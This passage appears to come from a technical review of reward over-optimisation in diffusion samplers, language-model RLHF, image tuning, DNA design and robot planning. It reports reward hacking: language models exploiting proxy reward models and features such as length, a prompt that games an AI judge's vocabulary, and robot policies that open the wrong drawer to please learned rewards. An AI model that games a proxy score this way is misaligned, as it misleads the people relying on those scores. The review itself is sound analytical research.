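The benefit of extra guesses grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that samples from a k-guess sampler differ from those of the one-guess sampler by at most a constant times √(log k), so going from 8 guesses to a million raises the limit by a factor of only 2.6. The bound holds because a weighted average of k guesses cannot lie beyond the most extreme of them, and the expected maximum of k draws from a standard Gaussian is at most √(2 log k).

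The limit does not depend on how far the peak is from the data, but the error in the mean is proportional to that distance. If the theorem's lower bound on the number of guesses needed to correct the mean is 8 at one distance, it is 8⁴ = 4,096 at twice that distance. A few guesses might be enough for a peak close to the data, so the theorem does not show that extra guesses are always useless.

A cheaper correction is to weaken the guidance by the factor by which it is too strong. This gives the damping schedule

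λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ × variance of the clean sample given the noisy one).

With λ = 1 and data of variance 1, the correction factor starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway through and rises to almost 1 by the end. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, this correction recovers the exact tilt with the computation of a single guess. A constant reduction in λ cannot do this. Lowering λ to 0.55 would bring the one-guess variance to the correct 0.33, but the mean would still move 77% of the way instead of 67%.

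AdaMaG instead weakens label guidance over the run, because it responds to a spreading effect that rises near the end. Damping corrects for uncertainty about the final sample, which is greatest early on.

For images, nobody knows the right variance, so the user has to tune it. In a two-dimensional test with a non-quadratic, two-peaked reward, damping only partly corrected the crowding.

### Choosing between distant clusters

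Few-guess samplers also fail when the best samples lie in a different cluster from the one the noisy sample is approaching. A random guess usually lands in the cluster being approached, and its gradient points only toward improvements within that cluster. The exact sampler accounts for every possible ending, so a cluster with a very high reward can attract samples from far away.

Dandapanthula and Boffi show this with two equal clusters centred at −5 and 5. The reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and guidance from any finite number of guesses has no effect. With λ = 5, the exact tilt would put 99.3% of samples in the better cluster, but only half end up there.

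Best-of-n selection draws n complete samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. At least one sample is in the better cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 75% for n = 2 and 99.6% for n = 8. Simulations gave 74.0% and 99.6%. Best-of-n can overshoot the tilt, because this probability approaches 1 as n grows, whatever the value of λ. In this example, about 7 draws match it.

The step-shaped reward is an extreme choice. With a smooth bump centred at 3 in its place, guidance alone moved samples towards the better cluster.

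They also trained a generator on points spread evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard, with the reward highest near one point. The total variance was 0.46 for the exact tilt, 1.93 with one guess and 1.40 with eight. The few-guess samples were too spread out, the opposite of the single-Gaussian result, because guidance failed to gather them into the squares with the highest reward. The published figures cover reward and variance, but not how many samples landed in the empty squares.

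### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then steered FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. Some of their rewards were simple formulas. When they rewarded blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur and turned a candlelit artist's studio into a flat blue image without the artist. When they rewarded brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene. Damped guidance kept the fox orange and kept the artist and the welder in their scenes, while still producing very blue or bright images. They saw similar improvements with ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences.

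These comparisons are suggestive but weak. Each setting produced four images, and nobody measured their realism. Damped guidance was also weaker than ordinary guidance for much of the run. In most of the examples, it used λ = 100 with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, so its strength began at 33 and was only 48 at t = 0.9. Ordinary guidance used a constant 50 or 100. The experiments included runs at a lower constant strength, but readers have to compare the pictures by eye. The sampler also rescaled every push to a standard size, a step that is not in the theory.

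In a test on a neon diner sign, a vision-language model estimated the probability that the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable, and this estimate was also the reward. Each method produced 20 images.

| Method | Average for one image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

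With one guess, guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, so the result is better described as failed optimisation than as reward hacking (over-optimisation), which is what Dandapanthula and Boffi call it. For a single image, the advantage of damped guidance over no guidance is within the margin of error, and when the best of 16 images is kept, all four methods are nearly equal. Most of the improvement comes from selecting the best of several images. Keeping the best of four unguided images takes 28 to 60 seconds and gives a reward of 0.885, while one image guided by eight guesses takes 37 to 76 seconds and averages 0.776.

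### A wrong reward and an overshooting sampler

Yuan and colleagues study a learned reward that is wrong away from its training data, together with an imperfect generator. Dandapanthula and Boffi study a sampler that goes too far even with the right reward and a perfect generator. The one-dimensional example shows how differently these failures behave. Keep the learned reward's peak at 3 and λ at 1, and suppose that the true reward has the same shape but peaks either at 3 or at 1. The average true reward is then:

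| Sampler | True peak at 3 (learned reward right) | True peak at 1 (learned reward wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −10.0 | −2.0 |
| Exact tilt | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| One guess | −0.2 | −5.1 |

Overshooting raises the true reward if the learned reward is right, but it also makes the samples less varied and less typical. If the learned reward is wrong, the exact tilt still does better than no guidance in this example, while overshooting does much worse.

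A wrong reward and an overshooting sampler also need different remedies. Grading samples near the learned peak would show that the peak is in the wrong place, but the one-guess sampler would still overshoot the corrected peak. Damping would bring the sampler back to the exact tilt of its reward, even if that reward is wrong. On FLUX.1, the failures with the blueness formula cannot come from a badly trained reward network, because the formula doesn't use one. The failures with ImageReward could come from either problem. Comparing the learned reward with the true reward would detect only a wrong reward, because when the learned reward is right, the two scores are equal even if the sampler overshoots.

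## Experiments that compare learned rewards with true quality

Experimenters have to compare a learned reward with a better measure of quality to find out whether it is wrong. No exact measure of human taste exists, so experiments use a stand-in for the true reward, such as a second reward model, a network trained on held-out laboratory data, or human judges. If the stand-in has the same fault as the learned reward, the comparison won't reveal it.

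To attribute the failure to drift, experimenters must also measure how far each sample is from the training data and check whether the reward errors are larger for the more distant samples. Most experimenters skip this step and infer that the samples have drifted because the reward rises while quality falls.

### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They optimised a language model against the proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. Because the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, any disagreement between the proxy's scores and the gold model's was the proxy's error.

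They optimised the proxy with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed

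gain = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α and β are constants that may depend on the size of the proxy and of its training set. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Since the KL divergence is d², 39% of the peak gain is lost when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and all of it is lost at about 7.4 times, whatever α and β are.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the damage depends on more than distance from the original model. Per unit of KL divergence, best-of-n raised and then lowered the gold score faster than reinforcement learning did. But the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so the proxy score indicated the damage better than the divergence did. Larger language models gave better answers and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the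 same divergence as those of smaller models.

At a given divergence, a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In this setup, the penalty therefore did no better than stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate network that scores new answers wrongly. Smaller models, and models held closer to the original, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length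 did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward does not always rise and then fall. It can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

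### Accuracy among the best answers

Optimisation mostly selects answers near the top of the proxy's scale, so errors there should do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for the reward tilt. They assume that the true scores of the original model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy gives the same spread of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. If T(u) is the true score of an answer with proxy score u, the tuned model beats the original model with probability

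∫ T(u) × exp(λu) du / ∫ exp(λu) du,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The formula gives these win rates:

| Answers that the proxy ranks in reverse order | Win rate at λ = 10 | Win rate at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| The worst half | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| The best tenth | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| The best half | 59.5% | 52.0% |

Reversing the worst half of the answers removes almost none of the benefit, while reversing the best half removes nearly all of it. With the best tenth reversed, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls slowly towards 90%.

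Every row in a column has the same KL divergence, about 1.3 at λ = 10 and 2.9 at λ = 50, so the distance moved cannot explain the differences between rows. In practice, the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effect of whatever differs between rows, because the original model seldom produces excellent answers, and a reward model trained on its output has few examples of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. They then refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of answers and asking it what distinguished the two. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more diverse set came from several strong models.

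They trained the small language model Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning with each kind of rubric. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They measured a rubric's accuracy by how often it agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers (from Qwen3-8B) and pairs of weak ones (from the base model).

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
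|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four diverse great pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The good pair gave better accuracy on weak answers and the great pair gave better accuracy on strong ones, and the great pair led to the better language model. The last two rows do not fit as neatly, since the diverse pairs gave the highest win rates with slightly lower accuracy on strong answers. (Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% does not mean that a rubric was worse than guessing.)

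In longer training runs, models trained with the original rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics on several diverse pairs delayed the decline.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was deliberate, as in Gao and colleagues' design, but it means the win rates do not measure human preference. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, also improved, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse great pairs.

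### Answers outside the reward model's data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests more directly whether unfamiliar answers cause the errors. It estimates which tokens can follow each partial answer in the reward model's training data, and counts an answer as unsupported if any token in it has zero probability at that point. The reward model predicted preferences between supported answers well, but did poorly when answers were unsupported. Unsupported answers also tended to become more common as training continued.

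The proposed remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the value function, which estimates the reward to expect from a partly written answer. The changed function penalises continuations outside the reward model's training data, so training steers the model away from them. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any change in how often the model gives each answer, including a shift from poor answers to good ones when both are within that data.

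This is good evidence that reward errors and unfamiliarity go together, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as length. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers would be unsupported. A reward model that misjudged long answers would then seem to misjudge unsupported ones. The definition of "unsupported" also needs a cutoff in practice, since every token has some probability.

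### Sharp reward landscapes

An image can also fool a reward network without moving far. Researchers have long known that changes too small to see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that reward tuning finds similar weaknesses in reward networks. They define the sharpness of the reward around an image x as

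reward at x − lowest reward within a distance ρ of x,

averaged over images. In practice they estimate the lowest reward by taking one step of length ρ down the reward's gradient.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned to maximise HPSv2, a reward network trained on people's choices between images, and sharpness was tracked during training. The experiment used PickScore and ImageReward, two other networks trained on such choices, as its measure of human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

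These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Both measures of "human preference" are learned rewards, which may share HPSv2's faults. The measurements also come from one model at different points in training, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

Kim and Sim provide better evidence with an intervention. They tuned generators on a flattened reward, which gives each image the lowest value found near it, and also made the result less sensitive to small changes in the generator's weights. On one set of prompts, ordinary tuning with AlignProp raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore reached 21.53. Seventeen people also compared some of the images, but Kim and Sim describe that study as too small for definite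 conclusions.

If this explanation is right, a reward can fail very close to an ordinary image, and a limit on distance from the data would have to be extremely tight to prevent such failures. Kim and Sim did not measure that distance.

### Velocities that grow too long

*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different side effect of reward tuning in flow models. Three tuning methods each made the model's velocity vectors 5% to 15% longer than the original model's. A flow model builds an image by adding up velocities, so a 10% increase in their length raises the squared length of the final compressed code by about 20%. The decoded images had too much contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural colours. In two settings, the variation in brightness across an image rose by 24% and 46%.

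Shortening the velocities during sampling, which helps with classifier-free guidance, hardly changed the reward here, and the images still looked over-sharpened. NormGuard instead adds a penalty during training whenever a velocity is longer than the original model's.

They tested the penalty in seven combinations of generator, tuning method and reward. In all seven, two AI judges, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, chose the images made with NormGuard more often. For example, with Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore and one of the tuning methods, the reward was almost the same with NormGuard (0.866) as without it (0.869), but GPT-4.1 chose the NormGuard image in 67% of comparisons and the other image in 30%. A detector of AI-generated images also rated NormGuard's images more realistic in six of the seven.

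In these experiments, the reward neither favoured nor penalised the distortion on average. Over 6,400 samples, the estimated effect of longer velocities on the reward varied widely, but its mean was close to zero. Training apparently lengthened the velocities without increasing the reward much by doing so, and Pan and colleagues do not know why. This differs from the usual account of drift, in which the optimiser moves towards unfamiliar samples because the reward network scores them too highly.

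Stopping ordinary tuning earlier did not produce results as good as NormGuard's. Pan and colleagues also report that NormGuard adds to the benefit of a KL penalty, but their comparison may be uneven, because the scores listed for ordinary tuning without a KL penalty match its step-160 checkpoint, while NormGuard's match its step-200 checkpoint. Velocity length, like the length of the codes produced by strong guidance, is only an indirect sign of distance from real images.

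### Training the reward near the generator's samples

Another approach is to make the reward's training data more like the samples it will judge. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for four visual attributes: muscular bodies, oil painting, a faded vintage look, and Japanese animation in video.

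First, they generated thousands of pairs of samples. The two samples in each pair had the same starting noise and the same prompt, except that one prompt also included the attribute. They then ran the calibrated nearest-neighbour test but swapped the roles of real and generated data. A real example counted as within the generator's support if its average distance to its ten nearest generated samples was below the 95% threshold.

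The real examples kept their labels, but the selection changed how often the reward network saw them. For images, positive examples within the generator's support made up 38% of the training draws and other positive examples made up 12%. The full method also looked for negative examples whose content was similar to that of the positive ones, so that the network would learn the attribute rather than the subjects that usually come with it.

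The table shows how strongly the tuned generators expressed each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores come from networks that were not used in the tuning.

| Training data for the reward | Muscular | Oil painting | Vintage | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 51.8 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| Real examples, unselected | 57.3 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| Generated examples only | 55.0 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
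| Real examples, selected by support | 59.2 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 |
| Real examples, selected by support and content | 62.9 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 68.7 |

Selecting by support alone improved results for three attributes, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and slightly worsened them for oil painting. Adding the content match gave the best results for muscular bodies and oil painting, but not for the other two attributes.

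The reward trained only on generated examples did worst on all four attributes, although its training data matched the generator perfectly. A likely reason is that its labels were poor. They recorded what the prompt asked for, but the generator often expressed the attribute weakly.

Weng and colleagues also limited how much the generator could gain from very high rewards, by making the reward flatten out around the 75th percentile of scores for real positive examples. For animation, this lowered the attribute's strength slightly, from 69.5 to 68.7, but raised an automatic quality score from 3.91 to 4.00. In image training, quality still fell as optimisation continued, but less than with the unmodified reward.

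These results suggest that better training-data coverage near the generator's samples can improve a reward. Weng and colleagues used distance only to choose training data, so the results do not establish how reward error varies with distance.

### Cautious rewards for DNA and RNA

With biological sequences, the generator's data and the graded data often differ greatly in size and content. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two resulting risks. A new sequence may be invalid because it is unlike the generator's data, or valid but unlike the graded data. Their method, BRAID, addresses the first risk with a KL penalty and the second by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward. Its target is otherwise the usual reward tilt. One version estimates the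 uncertainty from the distance between a sequence's features and those of the graded data. The other trains several reward networks on resampled data and uses their lowest prediction.

Uehara and colleagues prove that the method performs nearly as well as any generator that the graded data cover well. The proof requires the uncertainty estimate to be at least as large as the reward's true error for every valid sequence. This is hard to guarantee with neural networks on unfamiliar sequences, where all the networks could make the same mistake.

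The BRAID experiments used about 700,000 DNA sequences that control gene activity and 300,000 RNA sequences that affect protein production, all with laboratory measurements. One part of each collection was used to train a separate network, which served as the true reward. The top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences were removed from the rest, so that finding the best designs required extrapolation. Both versions of BRAID obtained higher true rewards than tuning on the ordinary learned reward. Ordinary tuning did better than guidance towards high rewards in the style of Yuan and colleagues.

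The network that served as the true reward is only a rough simulator. It was trained on real measurements withheld from the reward model, but it too may be wrong about sequences unlike any that the laboratories measured. Uehara and colleagues also used up to 2,400 of its scores per method to decide when to stop training and how cautious to make the method. The results therefore describe each method near its best, and could differ if nobody could check the true reward during training.

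An image experiment in the same paper shows what happened when ordinary tuning ran too long. The learned reward predicted an image's beauty. The stand-in for the true reward was a larger beauty predictor trained on LAION data, with the score set to zero if a vision-language model did not detect the animal named in the prompt.

| Stage of ordinary tuning | Average score | Images without the requested animal |
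|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The zeros account for the whole collapse. Images that still showed the right animal averaged about 7.4 at checkpoint 3 and 7.3 at checkpoint 4, both well above the score before tuning. Uehara and colleagues report that the LAION predictor itself also gave high scores to nearly identical images that did not match their prompts, so a reward network that copied it perfectly would have had the same problem. The main fault was that the reward did not include the prompt, and more accurate scores for unfamiliar images would not have fixed that.

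### A failure without unfamiliar outputs

A small example by Wahi separates the effect of drift from the effect of a bad reward. A model can produce only five outputs, and two proxies overrate different ones:

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
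| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e. Proxy B is nearly right about everything except a, the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n selection then gives these average true rewards:

| Number of draws | Selecting with proxy A | Selecting with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

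With proxy A, the true reward rises and then falls as the number of draws increases, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A few draws are enough to find the excellent output c, but with many draws the rare, overrated outputs are selected. With proxy B, the true reward falls from the start. At eight draws, 99.6% of the selections are a and almost none are d or e, so the selections do not move towards unfamiliar outputs.

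KL divergence would be a misleading warning sign here, because the successful model has moved further from the original than the failed one. The divergence is 1.11 for eight draws with proxy A, the best result in the table. With proxy B it never exceeds 0.69, because the original model already produces output a half the time.

Reweighting the outputs with the reward tilt gave the same pattern. With proxy A, the true reward peaked at about 0.67 and fell to 0.40 at λ = 20, while with proxy B it fell to about 0.09. Wahi also tried a more restricted way of changing the probabilities, as a stand-in for rewriting a prompt. At its largest budget, the true reward was 0.60 with proxy A and 0.04 with proxy B, so the restriction protected against proxy A's errors on rare outputs but not against proxy B's error on a common one.

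Limiting the KL divergence can still limit how much optimisation changes the proxy's average error. Wahi notes that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, this change is at most M × √(KL/2). With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. But the limit does not reduce errors that are already present. Before any optimisation, proxy B overrates the average output by 0.44, while proxy A is almost exactly right on average.

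The two faults therefore need different tests. Grading a sample of ordinary outputs would immediately reveal the fault in proxy B but could easily miss the one in proxy A. A rule against unfamiliar outputs, like the one in BSPO, would make proxy A safe by excluding d and e, but it would not help with proxy B.

In a real case from Wahi's earlier work, a revised prompt made a system explain its decisions in the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

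### Evidence that links reward error to distance

Of these experiments, only the behaviour-supported study divided a real model's outputs into two groups by familiarity and compared the reward's accuracy on each. Gao and colleagues measured reward error alongside KL divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution changed but does not identify which answers the proxy misjudged. The simulation by Yuan and colleagues measured both true reward and distance, but only as averages. Wahi's example is exact but uses invented outputs.

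The other studies infer the role of drift from the effects of changing something else, such as the reward's training data, sharpness or conservatism. Their remedies could work for reasons unrelated to drift. For example, subtracting an uncertainty estimate also weakens the reward, and a weaker reward delays over-optimisation regardless of where the reward's errors occur.

A more direct test would leave the generator's drifted samples as they are, grade some of them by hand, and retrain the reward model with those grades. If the retrained model scored the remaining drifted samples correctly, the original failure came from missing training data in that region. If it still scored them too high, the reward model would have a fault that more training data from that region does not fix.

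## Tests in which generated plans and designs are carried out

Experimenters can test a generated robot plan by carrying it out instead of relying on a predicted reward. They mostly do this in physics simulators, which compute how the robot moves and record exactly where everything ends up.

A diffusion planner learns from recordings of a robot's behaviour. In Diffuser, an early planner, each training sample is a stretch of behaviour, written as a list of states (such as positions, joint angles and speeds) and actions. To plan, the model starts from noise and denoises it step by step into such a list. After each step, the program overwrites the first state with the robot's current one. A second network predicts the plan's return (its total reward), and the gradient of that prediction guides the sampling. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

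Other planners generate only states and leave the actions to a separate network. Decision Diffuser generates a path of states, and an inverse dynamics model infers the action that leads from each state to the next. A subgoal planner generates a single state for the robot to reach a short time later, and a controller chooses the movements. A plan can therefore be off the support because it contains an impossible state, such as a position inside a wall, or because no movement connects two states that are each possible.

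### Subgoals under stronger guidance

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the guidance strength of a trained subgoal planner in two simulated tasks. In AntMaze-Giant, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. In Scene-Play, a robot arm handles a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons that lock them.

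The planner uses classifier-free guidance with the final goal as the label. Strong guidance favours subgoals from which the recorded robot was more likely to reach the goal. For example, if passing through a certain state doubles the estimated chance of success, its weight relative to an average state is 2 at γ = 1 and 2³ = 8 at γ = 3. (This is the tilted target, which guided samplers only approximate.)

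Zhang and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the recordings, then averaged the distances from the subgoals to their nearest recorded states. They also checked whether each subgoal was a valid state and whether the controller reached it within 25 steps in the maze or 20 for the arm.

| Task | γ | Task success | Valid and reached | Valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
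| AntMaze-Giant | 1 | 46.0% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 3 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 100.0% | 1.7 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 5 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 10 | 27.0% | 40.6% | 96.9% | 2.1 |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 35.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 50.4% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
| Scene-Play | 5 | 62.6% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| Scene-Play | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

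Moderate guidance raised success by 23 points in the maze and 27 points for the arm, even though the subgoals were slightly farther from the data and harder to reach. The planner proposes a new subgoal at each step, so the robot doesn't need to reach every one, and a subgoal that is too far away can still help if it is in a useful direction. At γ = 10, all four measures were worse than at moderate strengths. Success fell well below its γ = 1 level in the maze, but only back to about that level in Scene-Play.

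Most of the unreached subgoals at γ = 10 were valid states. In the maze, 3.1% of subgoals were invalid and 56.3% were valid but not reached. For the arm, 15.6% were invalid and 39.1% were valid but not reached. The distance measure would miss many of these failures because it compares a subgoal with every recorded state, regardless of where the robot is. A position at the far end of the maze may be close to recorded states but impossible to reach in 25 steps. For a planner, the relevant support is the set of states the robot can soon reach from its current state.

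The study also varied the number of sampling steps at moderate guidance. Success improved up to 10 or 20 steps and then levelled off, with small declines at 50 on some tasks. Coarse steps therefore probably caused few of the remaining failures at moderate guidance. The runs at γ = 10 all used 20 steps, so they don't show whether finer steps would have reduced the drift under strong guidance.

### Asking for a higher return

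*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) includes an earlier test of Decision Diffuser, which takes the desired return as an input. The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and averaged the actual return over ten episodes for each requested return. The actual return began to fall once the requested return passed 320, although the highest possible return is 400.

The paper attributes the decline to distribution shift, as in the theory of Yuan and colleagues, but the test did not measure how far the planned states were from recorded ones. The inverse dynamics model could also have produced poor actions for unfamiliar pairs of states, so the planner may not have caused the whole decline.

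### Projecting plans onto nearby recordings

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, tried to correct drift during planning, which they blame on a crude approximation in the guidance. Exact guidance towards the reward tilt uses the log of the average of exp(λ × return) over possible clean plans, as in the exact sampler of Dandapanthula and Boffi. Planners usually train the return network by least squares, so it learns the plain average return instead, and more training would not remove the difference. If a noisy plan is equally likely to lead to a return of 0 or 4, the plain average is 2, while the exact formula with λ = 1 gives about 3.3.

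Lee and Choi also claim that, for some noisy plans, the resulting gradient error is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. Their proof does not support this in general. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, the error given by their formula stays below a fixed limit at each noise level, however large d is. A gradient error also need not point away from the data. The support for their method, LoMAP, therefore comes from the experiments.

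LoMAP needs no extra training. At each denoising step, it does the following:

1. Take an ordinary guided step.
2. Estimate the clean plan from the noisy one.
3. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
4. Add noise to those trajectories to match the plan's current noise level.
5. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary, and keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance.
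6. Project the noisy plan onto the subspace that those directions span.

The projection removes any part of the plan that the nearby recordings cannot account for. To test it, Lee and Choi chose random starts and goals in a simulated maze and generated several plans for each pair. The table gives the share of pairs for which at least one plan went through a wall. The last column is for a rival method that uses a description of the walls to steer plans away from them.

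| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with LoMAP | Steering away from known walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% | 61% |

If every plan had the same independent chance of going through a wall, and 50% of pairs had at least one such plan among ten, about 88% would have one among thirty. Diffuser's rate for thirty plans was only 66%, so the bad plans must have been concentrated in certain pairs. With LoMAP, the rate hardly rose after ten plans, but about a third of the pairs still had at least one plan that went through a wall. This may be because the nearest recordings sometimes run on both sides of a wall, so a blend of them crosses it.

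The plans also worked better when the simulated robots carried them out. In the largest maze with a fixed goal, the average score rose from 123.0 to 151.9. Across nine sets of recordings of walking and running robots, it rose from 77.5 to 82.8. The largest gain was in AntMaze with a two-level planner, where LoMAP corrected the subgoals and raised the average from 55.3 to 86.7. For the walking and running robots, Lee and Choi also compared each planned state with the state that the simulator reached after the planned action. The difference shrank in all nine sets, so the plans were more physically consistent.

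These results are better evidence that drift does harm than an improved image score would be, because the simulator measures the outcome directly. But Lee and Choi acknowledge that the method may prevent the planner from finding new behaviour that would work better, because it keeps plans close to the recordings.

### Robots trained on a visual reward

A robot can also fail by doing something familiar that the learned reward overrates. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies using three reward models, Robometer, RoboReward-8B and LIV, which compute rewards from camera images and a written instruction. The policies were diffusion models that generate short sequences of actions. In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a "wrong-object failure" meant opening the upper drawer instead.

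As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tested some of the trained policies, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 robot arm, running 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
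|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Actual drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Task success rose whichever reward was used, but policies trained with Robometer or RoboReward-8B also opened the wrong drawer far more often, which a developer who tracked only success would have missed. On the physical robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled these failures.

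In a larger set of simulator runs, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the policy would turn into actions. They tested the learned rewards Robometer and LIV on the drawer task and on stacking coloured cubes. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings, and the learned reward rose in all 11. In eight of the 29, the learned reward rose while task success clearly fell. In one drawer run, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. These frequencies apply only to the chosen tasks and rewards. Robometer failed in all five drawer runs, while LIV did not increase wrong-drawer failures in any of its six.

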